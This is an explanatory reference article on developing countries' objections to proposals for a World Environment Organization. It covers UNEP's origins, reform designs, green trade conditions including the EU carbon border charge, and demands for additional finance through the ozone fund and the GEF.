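# North–South politics of reforming international environmental institutions

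## The proposal, the existing UN programme and the two camps

A World Environment Organization (WEO) is a proposed United Nations body for the environment that would be stronger than the existing UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Governments created UNEP in 1972, and its headquarters are in Nairobi, Kenya. Since 1970 scholars, officials and heads of government have proposed designs for a replacement or an upgrade, under names such as Global Environment Organization and UN Environment Organization (UNEO). Governments have adopted none of them, but the Global Challenges Foundation's *Towards a Global Environment Agency* (2021) still treats upgrading UNEP to a WEO as an option.

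Many developing countries have resisted these plans or asked for something different. Most of their objections concern who would pay, who would gain and who would decide, rather than the goal of protecting the environment.

### What kind of body UNEP is

Within the UN, "programme" and "specialized agency" are terms with legal consequences. A programme is a subsidiary body that the General Assembly sets up by resolution, under Article 22 of the UN Charter. It has no founding treaty, and no parliament has to ratify anything. Charnovitz (2002), in *A World Environment Organization*, points out that the Assembly in 1972 strictly speaking established a Governing Council for UNEP and not UNEP itself. For decades that council had 58 member governments, and it reported to the Assembly through the UN's Economic and Social Council. (A decision of 2012 opened it to all UN members.)

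A specialized agency, such as the World Health Organization (WHO) or the International Labour Organization (ILO), is a separate organization with its own treaty, members and governing assembly. States join by ratifying the treaty. The UN Industrial Development Organization changed from a body inside the UN to a specialized agency in 1985, so there is a precedent. Biermann and Simonis (2000) observe in *Institutional reform of international environmental policy* that a WEO could start work without China or the United States, because the treaty binds only states that ratify it. A government that stayed outside would therefore have no obligations to the WEO.

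UNEP's legal form partly determines how it is funded. It relies mainly on voluntary contributions, many of them paid into an Environment Fund that dates from 1972. If it became a specialized agency, its members would owe assessed contributions under an agreed scale. In *Environmental policy integration and the architecture of global environmental governance*, Biermann, Davies and van der Grijp (2009) count the fixed budget among the main attractions of the change, since it would let the organization plan ahead. But a predictable budget may still be small. Biermann and Simonis concede that governments use even fixed membership dues for political leverage, and Charnovitz notes that funding for the trading system did not increase greatly when the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) became the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995.

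The two forms also differ in their powers. UNEP has a "catalytic" mandate, which means that it gathers information, prompts others to act and tries to coordinate them, but does not carry out projects in the field. Its council can support treaty negotiations but cannot adopt a legal instrument. The assembly of a specialized agency could adopt draft treaties that its committees had negotiated, and might approve certain regulations by qualified majority.

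Neither form confers much authority over other bodies. The World Bank and the Food and Agriculture Organization answer to their own governing bodies. So do the multilateral environmental agreements (MEAs), the treaties on subjects such as climate, biodiversity and hazardous waste, most of which have their own secretariats and meetings. Biermann and colleagues accept that an upgraded UNEP would have no new formal power over any of them, but argue for the upgrade because they expect a larger and better-funded staff to have more influence. Charnovitz doubts that legal status matters much. He argues that UNEP is as strong as governments have chosen to make it, and that they could strengthen it without renaming it. If he is right, advocates and opponents have both tended to overrate the legal upgrade, and a proposal's budget, powers and voting rules matter more.

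### Why governments chose a programme in 1972

The decision came out of the UN Conference on the Human Environment in Stockholm in June 1972. The political scientist Maria Ivanova, who has studied the archives of those negotiations, gives three reasons for the programme's modest form. UN agencies already did environmental work and guarded it. Governments distrusted UN bureaucracy and did not want to pay for more of it. And many participants thought the environment cut across agriculture, health, industry and shipping, so another sectoral agency seemed unsuitable.

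Charnovitz cites two documents from 1972 that also support this account. A committee of the Commission to Study the Organization of Peace, a private American research group, wrote that a new intergovernmental organization would offer the best possible coordination, but rejected the idea because it thought existing organizations would be hard to persuade to hand over their environmental functions. Charnovitz also cites the US National Academy of Sciences in support of the view that environmental concerns were too central to the UN's mission to be given to a "specialized" body.

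Many developing countries doubted that the environment deserved a global institution at all, as Najam (2005) recounts in *Developing Countries and Global Environmental Governance*, and they came to Stockholm reluctantly. Sweden took the initiative in creating UNEP and the United States was among its supporters, but the South rallied behind the new body only once it was clear that it would be based in Kenya. The UN General Assembly passed the founding resolution, *Institutional and financial arrangements for international environmental cooperation* (1972), on 15 December 1972 with 116 votes in favour, none against and 10 abstentions. The resolution opens by placing responsibility for environmental action primarily with governments.

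Southern opposition only partly explains why UNEP is a programme. Northern governments and the UN's own agencies also had reasons to keep it small, some of them unrelated to the North–South divide.

### The main designs

Lodefalk and Whalley (2002), in *Reviewing Proposals for a World Environmental Organisation*, found 17 proposals from 1992 to 2001. Some only called for the idea to be considered, while others detailed the organisation's structure and powers. The proposals drew on the ILO, the WHO, the GATT and the WTO, and in a few cases on the voting rules of the fund that helps developing countries protect the ozone layer. Only about half specified how the new body would make decisions, a large gap in a plan that has to win over governments worried about how much say they would have.

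Frank Biermann, a political scientist and one of the most persistent advocates of a WEO, sorts the proposals by how much they would change.

The mildest proposal would upgrade UNEP to a specialized agency on the model of the WHO or the ILO and leave every treaty and other organization in place. This addresses the complaint that UNEP lacks the standing, steady income and field mandate to help governments carry out environmental policy, especially in poorer countries.

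A second group of proposals, which Biermann calls streamlining, would have the WEO absorb the environmental treaties and their secretariats, roughly as the WTO brings together trade agreements. These proposals address fragmentation, since hundreds of environmental agreements operate with few formal links and can work against each other. Biermann and Simonis give the example of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Its credits for carbon stored in forests could reward a country for clearing species-rich old forest and planting fast-growing trees in its place, against the aims of the biodiversity treaty.

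Charnovitz thinks the WTO comparison fails because the GATT was already centralized and the WTO was built largely from revised GATT agreements. Requiring a government to ratify the convention on desertification before it may join a WEO would have no parallel in that history. The Kenyan scholar Calestous Juma raised the related difficulty that each treaty has its own governing body, and no secretariat can merge with another without that body's consent. Charnovitz would therefore let each treaty's governing body negotiate the terms on which the treaty joins the WEO. He also admits that his own side's plan worries him, because the treaties have been the most inventive part of environmental diplomacy and their independence may be part of the reason.

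The most ambitious design, hierarchization, would let the WEO decide by majority vote and punish states that break their commitments, for instance with trade sanctions. It is meant to address states' failure to carry out the environmental treaties they sign. Biermann and Simonis reject it. They argue that sanctions would be practicable only against developing countries, which would then either refuse to join or use their membership to weaken the standards. Their prediction is plausible but untested, and the record is more mixed. Brazil and India were among the 24 governments that called, in the Hague Declaration of 1989, for an authority to protect the atmosphere that could act even without unanimity. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only France signed, so attachment to sovereignty was at least as strong among the great powers as in the South.

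The policy scholar Konrad von Moltke developed clustering, an alternative that needs no new organization. It would group related treaties so that they share meetings, offices and reporting. The aim is to cut duplication without a fight over institutions. Biermann and colleagues object that the links would be weak and that somebody would still have to coordinate the clusters, which would again mean relying on UNEP despite its limits.

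Charnovitz sorts the proposals for a WEO by what would happen to UNEP. He thinks a WEO could realistically either grow around UNEP, which would keep its identity, its programmes and its place in Nairobi, or absorb UNEP and eventually dissolve it. He dismisses a WEO separate from UNEP, a WEO outside the UN and a set of several new organizations as politically unrealistic. He also rules out full centralization. No major government has an environment ministry as broad as such a body would be (an argument he takes from von Moltke), and the World Bank and the WHO would still need environmental staff of their own. Any WEO would therefore be responsible for only part of international environmental policy.

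### Who the South is

"North" here means the industrialized countries, and "South" means the developing countries that negotiate as a group. At the UN, the developing countries negotiate through the Group of 77 (G77), which began in the 1960s as a temporary caucus of 77 states and kept its name as it grew. In 2005 Najam counted 134 members plus China, an influential associate with special status. Julius Nyerere, the former president of Tanzania, called the G77 the "trade union of the poor".

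The Group of 77 has little formal organisation. Its foreign ministers meet once a year at the opening of the General Assembly. The chair rotates annually between Asia, Africa and Latin America, and the chairing country's delegation acts as the secretariat, with help from a very small staff in New York. In most UN negotiations the members agree on a joint position beforehand and the chair speaks for all of them. A position that has to suit more than 130 governments tends to be general, and it can hide considerable disagreement.

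The group's members do disagree. In climate talks, the oil exporters want very different things from the small island states, which are threatened by rising seas. African and other members quarrelled so badly over Africa's priority in the desertification convention that the group almost stopped working. Members also split over trade in genetically modified organisms, depending on what they export. Najam observes that they nearly always pursued these differences inside the group rather than leaving it.

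The countries of the South stay together partly because most of them have little leverage alone and partly because they see the subject in similar ways. Gareth Porter, Janet Welsh Brown and Pamela Chasek, whom Najam quotes, find that countries as different as Malaysia and Nicaragua hold a common view of how global environmental issues relate to economic relations between North and South.

Najam goes further, arguing that exclusion defines the South more than low income does. Its members are the countries that see themselves as shut out of the decisions that affect them. He takes the phrase "poverty of influence" from the 1990 report of the South Commission, a group of Southern leaders and thinkers. Singapore is some evidence for his view, since Biermann and Simonis note that it remains in the G77 despite having a higher income per head than many industrialized countries. The claim is hard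 to test cleanly, though, because most of the excluded countries are also poor, and a government that complains of having no voice may want one in order to get money. If Najam is right, a WEO that came with generous funds but left control with the donors would still meet resistance.

The division into two camps is a simplification. Brazil, Singapore and South Africa joined Germany in calling for a new organization in 1997. Biermann and colleagues counted many French-speaking developing countries as supporters of a UNEO in the mid-2000s, along with Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Ghana and Guatemala. IDDRI, a French policy institute, sorted the governments opposed to a WEO into three categories, one of which consisted of European countries.

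### Proposals from 1970 to 2012

The first proposal, by the American diplomat George Kennan, did little to reassure the South because it called for an agency made up of "a small group of advanced nations" (quoted in the reference entry *world environment organization*). Nearly all later designs were open to every state. Charnovitz traces most of the steps in the proposal's development up to 2001, and Biermann and colleagues trace those from 2003 to the late 2000s.

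- 1970: Kennan proposes an International Environmental Agency as a first step towards an International Environmental Authority.
- 1972: Lawrence David Levien publishes a plan for a World Environmental Organization modelled on the ILO; governments create UNEP.
- 1989: The Hague Declaration calls for an authority to protect the atmosphere.
- 1992: Geoffrey Palmer, a former prime minister of New Zealand, proposes a specialized agency called the International Environment Organization.
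- 1994: Daniel Esty, an American legal scholar, proposes a Global Environmental Organization on the model of the GATT.
- 1997: Leaders of Brazil, Germany, Singapore and South Africa ask the UN to consider an umbrella organization with UNEP as "a major pillar".
- 1998: President Jacques Chirac of France suggests that UNEP bring the treaty secretariats together and grow into a World Authority.
- 1998: Biermann and Simonis propose a World Environment and Development Organization.
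- 2001: A UN panel on development finance under Ernesto Zedillo, the former president of Mexico, recommends a Global Environmental Organization.
- 2003: France circulates a plan to turn UNEP into a specialized agency.
- 2007: The Paris Call for Action renews the French plan; Brazil soon afterwards seeks support for a joint body for environment and development.
- 2012: Several governments back a specialized agency at the UN Conference on Sustainable Development in Rio de Janeiro; UNEP remains a programme.

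Developing countries have raised six main objections to these plans. Rich countries would use the new body's standards as conditions for aid and loans. They would also use the standards to justify barriers against Southern exports. The organization would impose duties without supplying the money and technology to meet them. It would treat the environment separately from development, which most of these countries put first. It could draw power away from Nairobi, the seat of the first UN body of its kind in a developing country. The governments that dominate the World Bank would also dominate this body. All six objections are predictions about a proposed organization, so the evidence for or against them has to come mostly from existing institutions.

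## Fear of green conditions on aid and barriers to trade

Green conditionality means making aid, loans or market access depend on environmental performance. Many governments in the South have feared that a World Environment Organization (WEO) would make such conditions more common. Their complaints concern four kinds of measure, which people often conflate even though they differ in who sets the rule and whether a poor country can refuse it.

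### Four kinds of measure

Lenders and donors can attach environmental conditions to their money. In 1985 the World Bank suspended payments for Polonoroeste, a road-building and settlement programme in the Brazilian Amazon, because Brazil had not protected forests and indigenous land as it had promised. American environmental groups and members of the US Congress had pressed the Bank to act. Brazil had accepted the conditions when it signed the loan agreements, but a government that needs a loan is in a weak position to refuse them.

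Trade measures can also form part of a treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, members may not trade in the restricted chemicals with countries outside the treaty unless those countries can show that they meet the same limits. The ban stops producers from escaping the limits by moving abroad, and it gives outsiders a reason to join. It applied to rich and poor outsiders alike, and developing countries that joined had ten extra years to comply. China and India still stayed out until members agreed on a fund to help pay for compliance. Every UN member had joined by 2009, so the original ban no longer applies to any country.

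A country can instead restrict imports on its own, as the United States did in two disputes that did much to shape Southern opinion. In 1990 it banned yellowfin tuna from Mexico because Mexican boats killed too many dolphins. Mexico complained to the GATT, and in 1991 a panel found against the United States, largely because the ban concerned how foreigners fished outside American jurisdiction rather than the tuna as a product. The GATT's members never adopted the panel's report.

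The United States barred shrimp from countries that did not require trawlers to use devices that let sea turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the WTO. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a country could restrict imports to protect turtles, but found that the United States had applied its law unfairly. It had negotiated a turtle agreement with countries in the Americas and given some of them three years to adapt, while the Asian exporters had four months. The United States then revised its procedures and offered to negotiate, and in 2001 the Appellate Body let the ban stand.

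Product standards can shut out small exporters even when they treat domestic and foreign firms the same, because a small firm has to spread the cost of tests and paperwork over few sales. In *EU’s carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure*, Das (2026) describes how small and medium-sized Indian firms, especially steel exporters, face new reporting costs and weaker European demand.

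A WEO could itself adopt only the treaty-based measures among these. It would have no authority over the World Bank's loans or American import law, but it could affect both indirectly if lenders and importing countries used its standards for their own purposes.

### The objection step by step

The argument against giving a WEO strong powers runs as follows:

1. A strong environmental organization needs some means of enforcing its rules.
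2. It has no police or courts of its own to compel a state, so its usable tools are money and market access.
3. Losing aid or export markets hurts states that depend on them and hardly touches rich states.
4. Enforcement would therefore be one-sided, whatever the rules say about equal duties.

Chee and Khor (2001) came close to making this argument in *International Environmental Governance*, which they wrote for the Third World Network, a policy group in Malaysia, at the request of the chair of the G77. They noted that the UN is weak at securing compliance with environmental treaties, while the WTO can enforce its agreements and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank can attach conditions to loans. They warned that a new compliance system might end up monitoring only developing countries. As evidence, they pointed to the July 2001 Kyoto Protocol talks in Bonn, where key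 Northern governments seemed reluctant to let a body with fair membership supervise their commitments.

Yet Chee and Khor also thought enforcement could be useful for holding the North to its promises on emissions, money and technology. They most feared strong enforcement of an unfair agreement, which they called "the worst of both worlds". Their version of the objection therefore depends on what the rules contain and who controls the body that applies them, and it would not count against every WEO with enforcement powers.

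They also objected to conditionality for reasons that had little to do with green conditions. In their view, the IMF's economic conditions had destabilized countries from Africa to Indonesia and so increased the pressure on natural resources. Governments with that experience had reason to distrust new conditions from the same lenders, even ones with a good environmental purpose.

### From the 1972 conference to "another World Trade Organization"

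The suspicion goes back at least to the Stockholm conference, where some Southern critics charged that the North had grown rich without environmental limits and was now denying the South the same chance. The Founex report, which a panel of experts wrote in 1971 to prepare for the conference, had already warned of new trade barriers. In response, governments at Stockholm recommended that no state use the environment as a pretext for trade discrimination, and that there be compensation where environmental standards hurt exports, particularly those of developing countries. The recommendations were not binding, and no general compensation scheme followed.

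Twenty years later, and only months after the tuna ruling, governments returned to the subject at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Their declaration asked states to avoid unilateral action against environmental problems outside their own jurisdiction, and to base measures against global problems on international consensus as far as possible. It gave the South a principle to cite, but again no way to enforce it.

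After 1995, developing countries could compare a proposed environmental organization with the new WTO, which had binding rules, a dispute procedure and the power to authorize retaliation. Many thought the WTO worked against them. Chee and Khor called its governance undemocratic and complained that its patent rules made clean technology more expensive. They reported that an overwhelming majority in the intergovernmental group then discussing environmental governance did not favour a new institution such as a WEO. Von Moltke (2001), in *Whither MEAs?*, likewise found limited interest among developing countries in strengthening environmental governance when UNEP's council took up the subject that year.

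The comparison persisted after that round of talks. Before the 2012 Rio conference, Zakri Abdul Hamid, science adviser to the prime minister of Malaysia, said that diplomats from developing countries often reacted to the phrase "world organisation" by thinking it would be "another World Trade Organization (WTO) and that's the last thing we need". Zakri himself wanted a WEO, and his account is evidence of a mood among diplomats, not of any government's stated policy.

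### Why Esty's design fed the fear

Supporters of a world environmental body, as well as opponents, compared it with the WTO. Daniel Esty modelled his 1994 proposal for a Global Environmental Organization on the GATT and intended it to settle the conflict between trade and environmental policy. Charnovitz describes two groups that wanted such a body in the early 1990s. Environmentalists saw the GATT as a threat to environmental laws and wanted an agency that could stand up to it. Trade specialists wondered whether a better environmental system would lead governments to use fewer discriminatory trade measures. Esty shared both groups' concerns. His 1993 article "GATTing the Greens" called for greener trade rules as well as a stronger environmental organization.

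An exporting country in the South could see Esty's plan for a counterweight to the GATT as a threat. In the tuna dispute, the GATT panel had sided with Mexico against an American ban. A counterweight might weaken that protection, and it would impose binding obligations as the GATT did. Esty did not necessarily want to harm Southern exporters, and common fishing standards could have made the American ban unnecessary. But a government had to trust that the standards would be fair before it could see that benefit.

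Renato Ruggiero, then head of the WTO, added his support in 1998. He said after the shrimp ruling that linking trade and environmental policy would be far easier with "a house for the environment". This probably did not reassure the Asian governments that had just fought the American ban.

Charnovitz thought it naive to suppose that the WTO would have deferred more to environmental treaties if a WEO had existed as a counterweight. The ILO is a specialized agency with offices a kilometre or two from the WTO's, yet the WTO had less to do with it than with UNEP in Nairobi. If he is right, a WEO would have been less useful to environmentalists and less dangerous to exporters than either side expected.

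Some Southern critics also supported a counterweight to the trade and finance bodies, and Chee and Khor wanted a stronger UNEP partly for this reason. They feared that the WTO would become the judge of environmental treaties, and they knew of cases in which governments had used bilateral pressure to put trade rules first. They were quite willing to see someone challenge the WTO, but they objected to a centralized institution that the North might dominate.

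In *Breaking the Environmental Law Logjam*, Esty (2008) proposed a lighter design than his earlier one: a Global Environment Organization that would be streamlined, networked and largely "virtual". It would compare countries' performance and press governments to justify their failures, while decisions such as pesticide limits would stay national. He admitted that a "global EPA", an international counterpart to the US Environmental Protection Agency, raises worries about sovereignty. The later plan gives much less reason to fear trade penalties, although a donor or buyer could still act on a published ranking.

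### Does a strong organization have to punish?

Zakri answered the comparison with the WTO by saying that most UN agencies work differently. Agencies such as the WHO and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) advise their members and help them meet commitments they have already made.

The ILO, on which several WEO designs drew, is a partial exception. Its constitution allows it to recommend action against a member that ignores the findings of a formal inquiry. It first used this power in 2000, more than eighty years after it was founded, against Myanmar over forced labour, and used it again against Belarus in 2023 and Myanmar in 2025. Neither country is rich, which fits the Southern fear. But these cases concerned forced labour and the repression of trade unions, not a government's inability to afford a standard.

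Von Moltke gave a further reason to doubt that an institution needs penalties to be strong. He attributed much of the effectiveness of environmental treaties to the allegiance they win from officials, firms and private groups within countries. These treaties rely on scientific assessment, reporting and reviews of implementation, and he advised against modelling them on the trade system. He also observed that most global environmental agreements were created despite reservations or open opposition from the United States, which he thought inconceivable in the WTO. On this evidence, the claim that a strong body must punish is the weakest part of the objection. That claim applies mainly to the WEO designs that include trade sanctions.

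However, other bodies can give advice legal force. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the FAO and the WHO run together, writes food standards that no government has to adopt. Since 1995 the WTO's agreement on food safety has used those standards as a benchmark, and a country that wants stricter rules generally has to justify them scientifically. This link mostly helps exporters, because it limits what importing countries can demand. A development bank could similarly make a WEO's voluntary standard a condition for a loan, and the WEO's statute could not prevent that. Zakri's reply therefore addresses the fear of direct sanctions but leaves open how lenders and importers would use the organization's advice.

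### Who would bear the penalties?

A WEO could also use publicity, technical help or the suspension of voting rights, but funding and market access would still be its most forceful tools, and they affect states unequally. A threat to withdraw aid has no effect on a government that receives none, and the force of a trade penalty depends on the size of the market that closes. Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO case against the United States over online gambling, and in 2007 it gained the right to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, which was far too little to make the United States change its law.

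The convention on trade in endangered species offers a more direct comparison. Its members can recommend that all of them stop trading in wildlife with a country that fails to carry out the treaty. They have done so mostly against developing countries, although Italy was a target in 1992. Rich countries can therefore be penalized when the rule is clear and the other members act together. Even so, the prediction that penalties would fall more heavily on poor states is well founded, and a WEO's designers would find it the hardest part of the objection to answer.

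### The EU carbon border charge

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) makes importers pay for the greenhouse gases that foreign factories emit when making certain goods. The EU adopted it alone, so it shows what an exporting country may face when no international organization has set the rule. According to ETV Bharat's *Why Some Indian Exporters Have To Pay Europe For Carbon Emissions* (2026), the EU aims to put foreign producers on a par with European ones, which already pay for their emissions, and to stop companies from moving production to countries with weaker climate rules.

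The charge took full effect on 1 January 2026 and covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilizers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy one certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide that remains after deductions. Certificates for 2026 go on sale in February 2027, and importers must hand them in by 30 September 2027. The price follows auction prices in the EU's emissions trading system. It rose from €75.28 in the second quarter of 2026 to €82.32 in the third, according to SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026* (2026).

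The importer can declare the actual emissions of the plant that made the goods if an EU-accredited verifier confirms them. Otherwise the EU applies a default value for the country of origin, plus a mark-up of 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. The EU also makes a deduction for imports, because European steelmakers still receive some of their emission permits free. It calculates the deduction by multiplying a benchmark, a reference level of emissions for each product, by a "CBAM factor", which is 97.5% in 2026 and falls to zero in 2034, when the free permits end.

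Eurometal's *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component* sets out the formula, which amounts to this:

Charge per tonne = (emissions − benchmark × CBAM factor) × certificate price − carbon price already paid abroad

This example uses one tonne of ordinary hot-rolled steel, imported from India in the third quarter of 2026 without verified emissions data, and assumes that the producer has paid no carbon price in India that the EU would deduct. GreenSutra's *What default values apply to Indian steel exports under CBAM?* gives a default of 4.28 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM committee votes to accept benchmark and default emission values* gives a benchmark of 1.370 tonnes for blast-furnace steel.

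| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Default emissions with the 10% mark-up: 4.28 × 1.10 | 4.708 t |
| Deduction for free permits: 1.370 × 0.975 | 1.336 t |
| Emissions that the importer must cover | 3.372 t |
| Charge at €82.32 per tonne of carbon dioxide | about €278 |

This agrees well with OPIS's *Provisional CBAM Calculation Values Pass Committee Vote*, which put the charge at €270 a tonne for a cargo of Indian coil that sold in Italy for about €430 a tonne in December 2025. On default values, the charge is more than 60% of the price of the steel. The mark-up accounts for about €35 a tonne of the charge.

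Under the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), using default emissions values costs more than reporting verified emissions. Eurometal's *CBAM default-value cost seen nearing €300/t, importers warn* reports that importers who had seen a leaked draft of the rules expected to pay only €30–60 a tonne on coil from lower-emission Asian mills. IISD's *Navigating EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2026) calculates a charge of €87–150 a tonne on flat-rolled steel from Vietnam at that country's default value, and treats investment in monitoring and verification as a competitive priority. The charge thus works partly as a carbon tax and partly as a documentation standard, and small firms may find the documentation harder to manage than the tax.

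### Objections to the charge, and who pays it

India objects partly on grounds of fairness. The charge sets the same price per tonne of carbon for every country, while the climate treaties recognize common but differentiated responsibilities, the principle that states owe more if they have caused more harm and have more means. In 2021 Brazil, South Africa, India and China jointly called carbon border charges discriminatory and contrary to that principle. In 2024 China, on behalf of the four, asked to put such measures on the agenda of the UN climate conference.

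The Indian Express reports a more specific grievance from Indian industry in *US begins probe into EU's carbon border tax* (2026). Making steel from scrap produces the lowest emissions, but scrap makes up only about a fifth of the raw material for Indian steel, and the EU is moving to curb its scrap exports. European policy would then penalize India's blast furnaces while making it harder for India to switch to scrap. This is close to the older charge that rich countries deny poorer ones the means of development they once used themselves.

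The EU has a good answer to part of this. European producers pay for carbon too, and the formula deducts any carbon price a producer has already paid at home. A government that prices carbon itself can keep the money that would otherwise go to Europe. In October 2026, Indian and EU officials were still discussing how to count India's carbon pricing. But the deduction does little for a country that thinks it should pay a lower carbon price than Europe, or for a firm that cannot document its emissions.

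The burden of the EU's carbon border charge does not fall neatly along North–South lines. Dünya's *AB karbon faturasını artırdı* (2026) lists Ukraine, Türkiye, Russia, Canada and China, in that order, as the largest exporters of the covered goods to the EU by weight from 2023 to 2025. Of these, only China negotiates alongside the G77. For India, the covered exports amount to 0.2% of national income, according to a think-tank report cited by ETV Bharat, and iron and steel make up 90% of them. The national cost is therefore small but falls heavily on one industry. The Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian think tank, estimates that the charge will act as a tax of 20–35% on selected metal imports. Exposure may also grow, because EU governments agreed in June 2026 to extend the charge to more than 180 processed goods, subject to negotiations with the European Parliament, according to the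 news agency ANI's *EU Tightens Carbon Border Tax Rules* (2026).

The inequality is clearer in which countries can bargain over the charge. In an August 2025 joint statement on trade, the EU promised the United States that it would work on "additional flexibilities" in applying the charge. In October 2026 the US Trade Representative began an investigation of the charge, often a first step towards retaliation. India failed to get the charge into its own trade deal with the EU. It secured a clause that may entitle it to concessions the EU grants to others, but the clause brings no automatic exemption, according to Financial Express' *US probe into EU carbon border tax*. India may therefore gain most from pressure that the United States applies for its own reasons. This supports the claim that market power works one-sidedly, but here the EU and the United States hold that power, and neither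 needed a WEO to use it.

Supporters of a WEO can argue from the same facts that agreed rules would be better for exporters than rules that importers make alone. A WEO could host talks on common methods of measuring emissions, recognizing verifiers in developing countries, and longer transition periods for poor exporters. Experience suggests that agreed rules tend to soften unilateral measures without replacing them. After the shrimp ruling, the United States joined countries around the Indian Ocean in an agreement to protect turtles but kept its import ban. The 1992 climate convention already provides that climate measures, including unilateral ones, should not be a disguised restriction on trade, and the EU maintains that its charge complies. A WEO would help exporters like India only if large importers agreed to accept its methods in place of their own.

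## Demands for new money and technology

A government that joins an environmental treaty needs money and equipment as well as fair rules. Developing countries have asked since the early 1970s who would supply the money and equipment. They object to a World Environment Organization (WEO) because they say it would give them new duties and leave them to pay for most of the work.

### What additionality and differentiated responsibility demand

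Additionality is the demand that environmental money be added to development aid rather than taken out of it. Suppose a donor gives a country $100 million a year in aid and then promises $10 million for its forests. The forest money is additional if the other aid stays at $100 million. If the donor instead cuts the other aid to $90 million, the country receives the same total as before and has less freedom in spending it.

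Governments disagree about the baseline for judging whether a donor's environmental money is additional, because nobody can observe what the donor would have given without its promise of new money. One possible baseline is the donor's aid in the previous year. A stricter one is the UN aid target of 0.7% of the donor's national income. Only a handful of countries reach that target, so hardly any donor's environmental money would count as additional under it.

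The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which India and others cite against the EU's carbon charge, became Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration in 1992. It is based on countries' "different contributions to global environmental degradation" and on rich countries' technology and money. The United States stated at Rio that it did not accept any liability under the principle or any reduction in developing countries' duties. Payments based on a donor's wealth can be seen as help, but many Southern governments regard payments based on past harm as a debt.

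Each principle leads to particular institutional demands. Governments that want additional money ask for a separate fund because they can compare its contributions with donors' aid budgets. Governments that invoke differentiated responsibilities ask for a contribution scale that puts most of the cost on the North, later deadlines for the South, and duties that depend on the money arriving. Chee and Khor wanted a reformed system to apply differentiated responsibilities throughout the UN, in every environmental treaty and in the financial institutions.

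### The Environment Fund of 1972

UNEP's core fund began as an American proposal. In February 1972, President Richard Nixon suggested a voluntary UN environment fund of $100 million over five years and offered to pay $40 million if other countries supplied the rest.

Developing countries distrusted the plan for three reasons. They expected donors to take the money out of existing aid. They thought it would go to monitoring and pollution control, the concerns of industrialized countries, rather than to dirty water, bad housing and exhausted soil, which were their own worst environmental problems. And they feared that environmental safeguards would make dams, roads and factories more expensive without anyone paying the difference.

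Donor governments said that their contributions would come on top of development aid. In the resolution that created UNEP, the General Assembly decided that programmes under UNEP's fund should take account of the special needs of developing countries, and that these countries should receive additional finance to protect their development priorities. But the Assembly did not specify how much money was due, which governments had to pay it, or the baseline for judging whether it was additional. Without a baseline, a developing country could not prove its suspicion that a donor had relabelled existing aid.

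### Who pays for the ozone treaty, and for what

The Montreal Protocol came much closer to meeting both demands. In London in 1990, its members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund and acknowledged that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on money and technology. Industrialized members pay into the fund according to the UN's scale of assessments, and the amended treaty requires their contributions to be additional to other transfers.

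The first budget was $160 million for three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. The United States accepted the arrangement only on the understanding that it would set no precedent for other environmental problems.

The Multilateral Fund pays "incremental costs", the extra expense that a country bears because of the treaty. Take an invented refrigerator factory that has to replace an ozone-damaging coolant:

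| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| New equipment for the coolant line | $400,000 |
| Training and a licence for the new technology | $50,000 |
| More expensive chemicals, two years at $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Energy savings, two years at $20,000 | −$40,000 |
| Incremental cost | $530,000 |

If the owner also doubles the factory's output for another $300,000, the owner has to pay for that. In principle the grant is compensation that leaves the factory about as well off as it would have been without the treaty. It does not make the country richer, although a modernized factory may become more competitive.

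Under the Montreal Protocol, 99.5% of ozone-damaging substances have been phased out, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The treaty's fund was not the only reason, since chemical companies had developed substitutes and the treaty also restricted trade with countries that had not joined. But developing countries liked the arrangement. Chee and Khor report that these countries have always promoted separate funds for individual treaties, and that the North has refused every time since Montreal.

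The Multilateral Fund now also pays for reducing hydrofluorocarbons, coolants that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and its income has not kept up with its work. According to UNEP, the treaty's technical panel estimated the need for 2027–2029 at $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on $695 million ($360 million in new money and $335 million left over from earlier periods). This is 28% below the record $965 million for 2024–2026 and covers between 41% and 57% of the estimated need. allAfrica also gives an estimate of $1.1–1.3 billion for 2030–2032, so the gap will probably not close by itself. Even the South's preferred model, with an agreed scale and a binding rule on additionality, depends on what donors will accept every three years.

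### The Global Environment Facility

For other subjects the North preferred the Global Environment Facility (GEF), which began in 1991 as a pilot programme at the World Bank and serves several treaties at once. Donors pledge money voluntarily for four years at a time. The GEF also pays incremental costs, but only for projects with global benefits. If a coal-fired power station would cost $100 million and a wind farm with the same output $125 million, the GEF could consider paying the extra $25 million. The government would have to find the other $100 million. A project to improve one city's drinking water would normally get nothing, even if the city badly needed it, because the benefits are local.

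Many developing countries saw the Global Environment Facility (GEF) as a fund for the North's priorities. In *A World Environmental Organization?*, Whalley and Zissimos (2000) report complaints that donors had hardly consulted the future recipients when they created it, and that its place within the World Bank made it look like an instrument of the rich countries. Critics also said that green aid tended to support Northern consultants and Southern elites, and that some projects were too large for the recipients to manage efficiently. Whalley and Zissimos attribute the ozone fund's better reputation partly to its voting rule, which gives North and South equal weight.

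Chee and Khor agreed that the Global Environment Facility was too small for the growing number of treaties it served. They added that the treaties' members often gave it such vague guidance that it decided on many projects, and even policies, itself. But they thought its reform after the pilot phase set a useful precedent, because it gave the South a larger role in running a financial institution.

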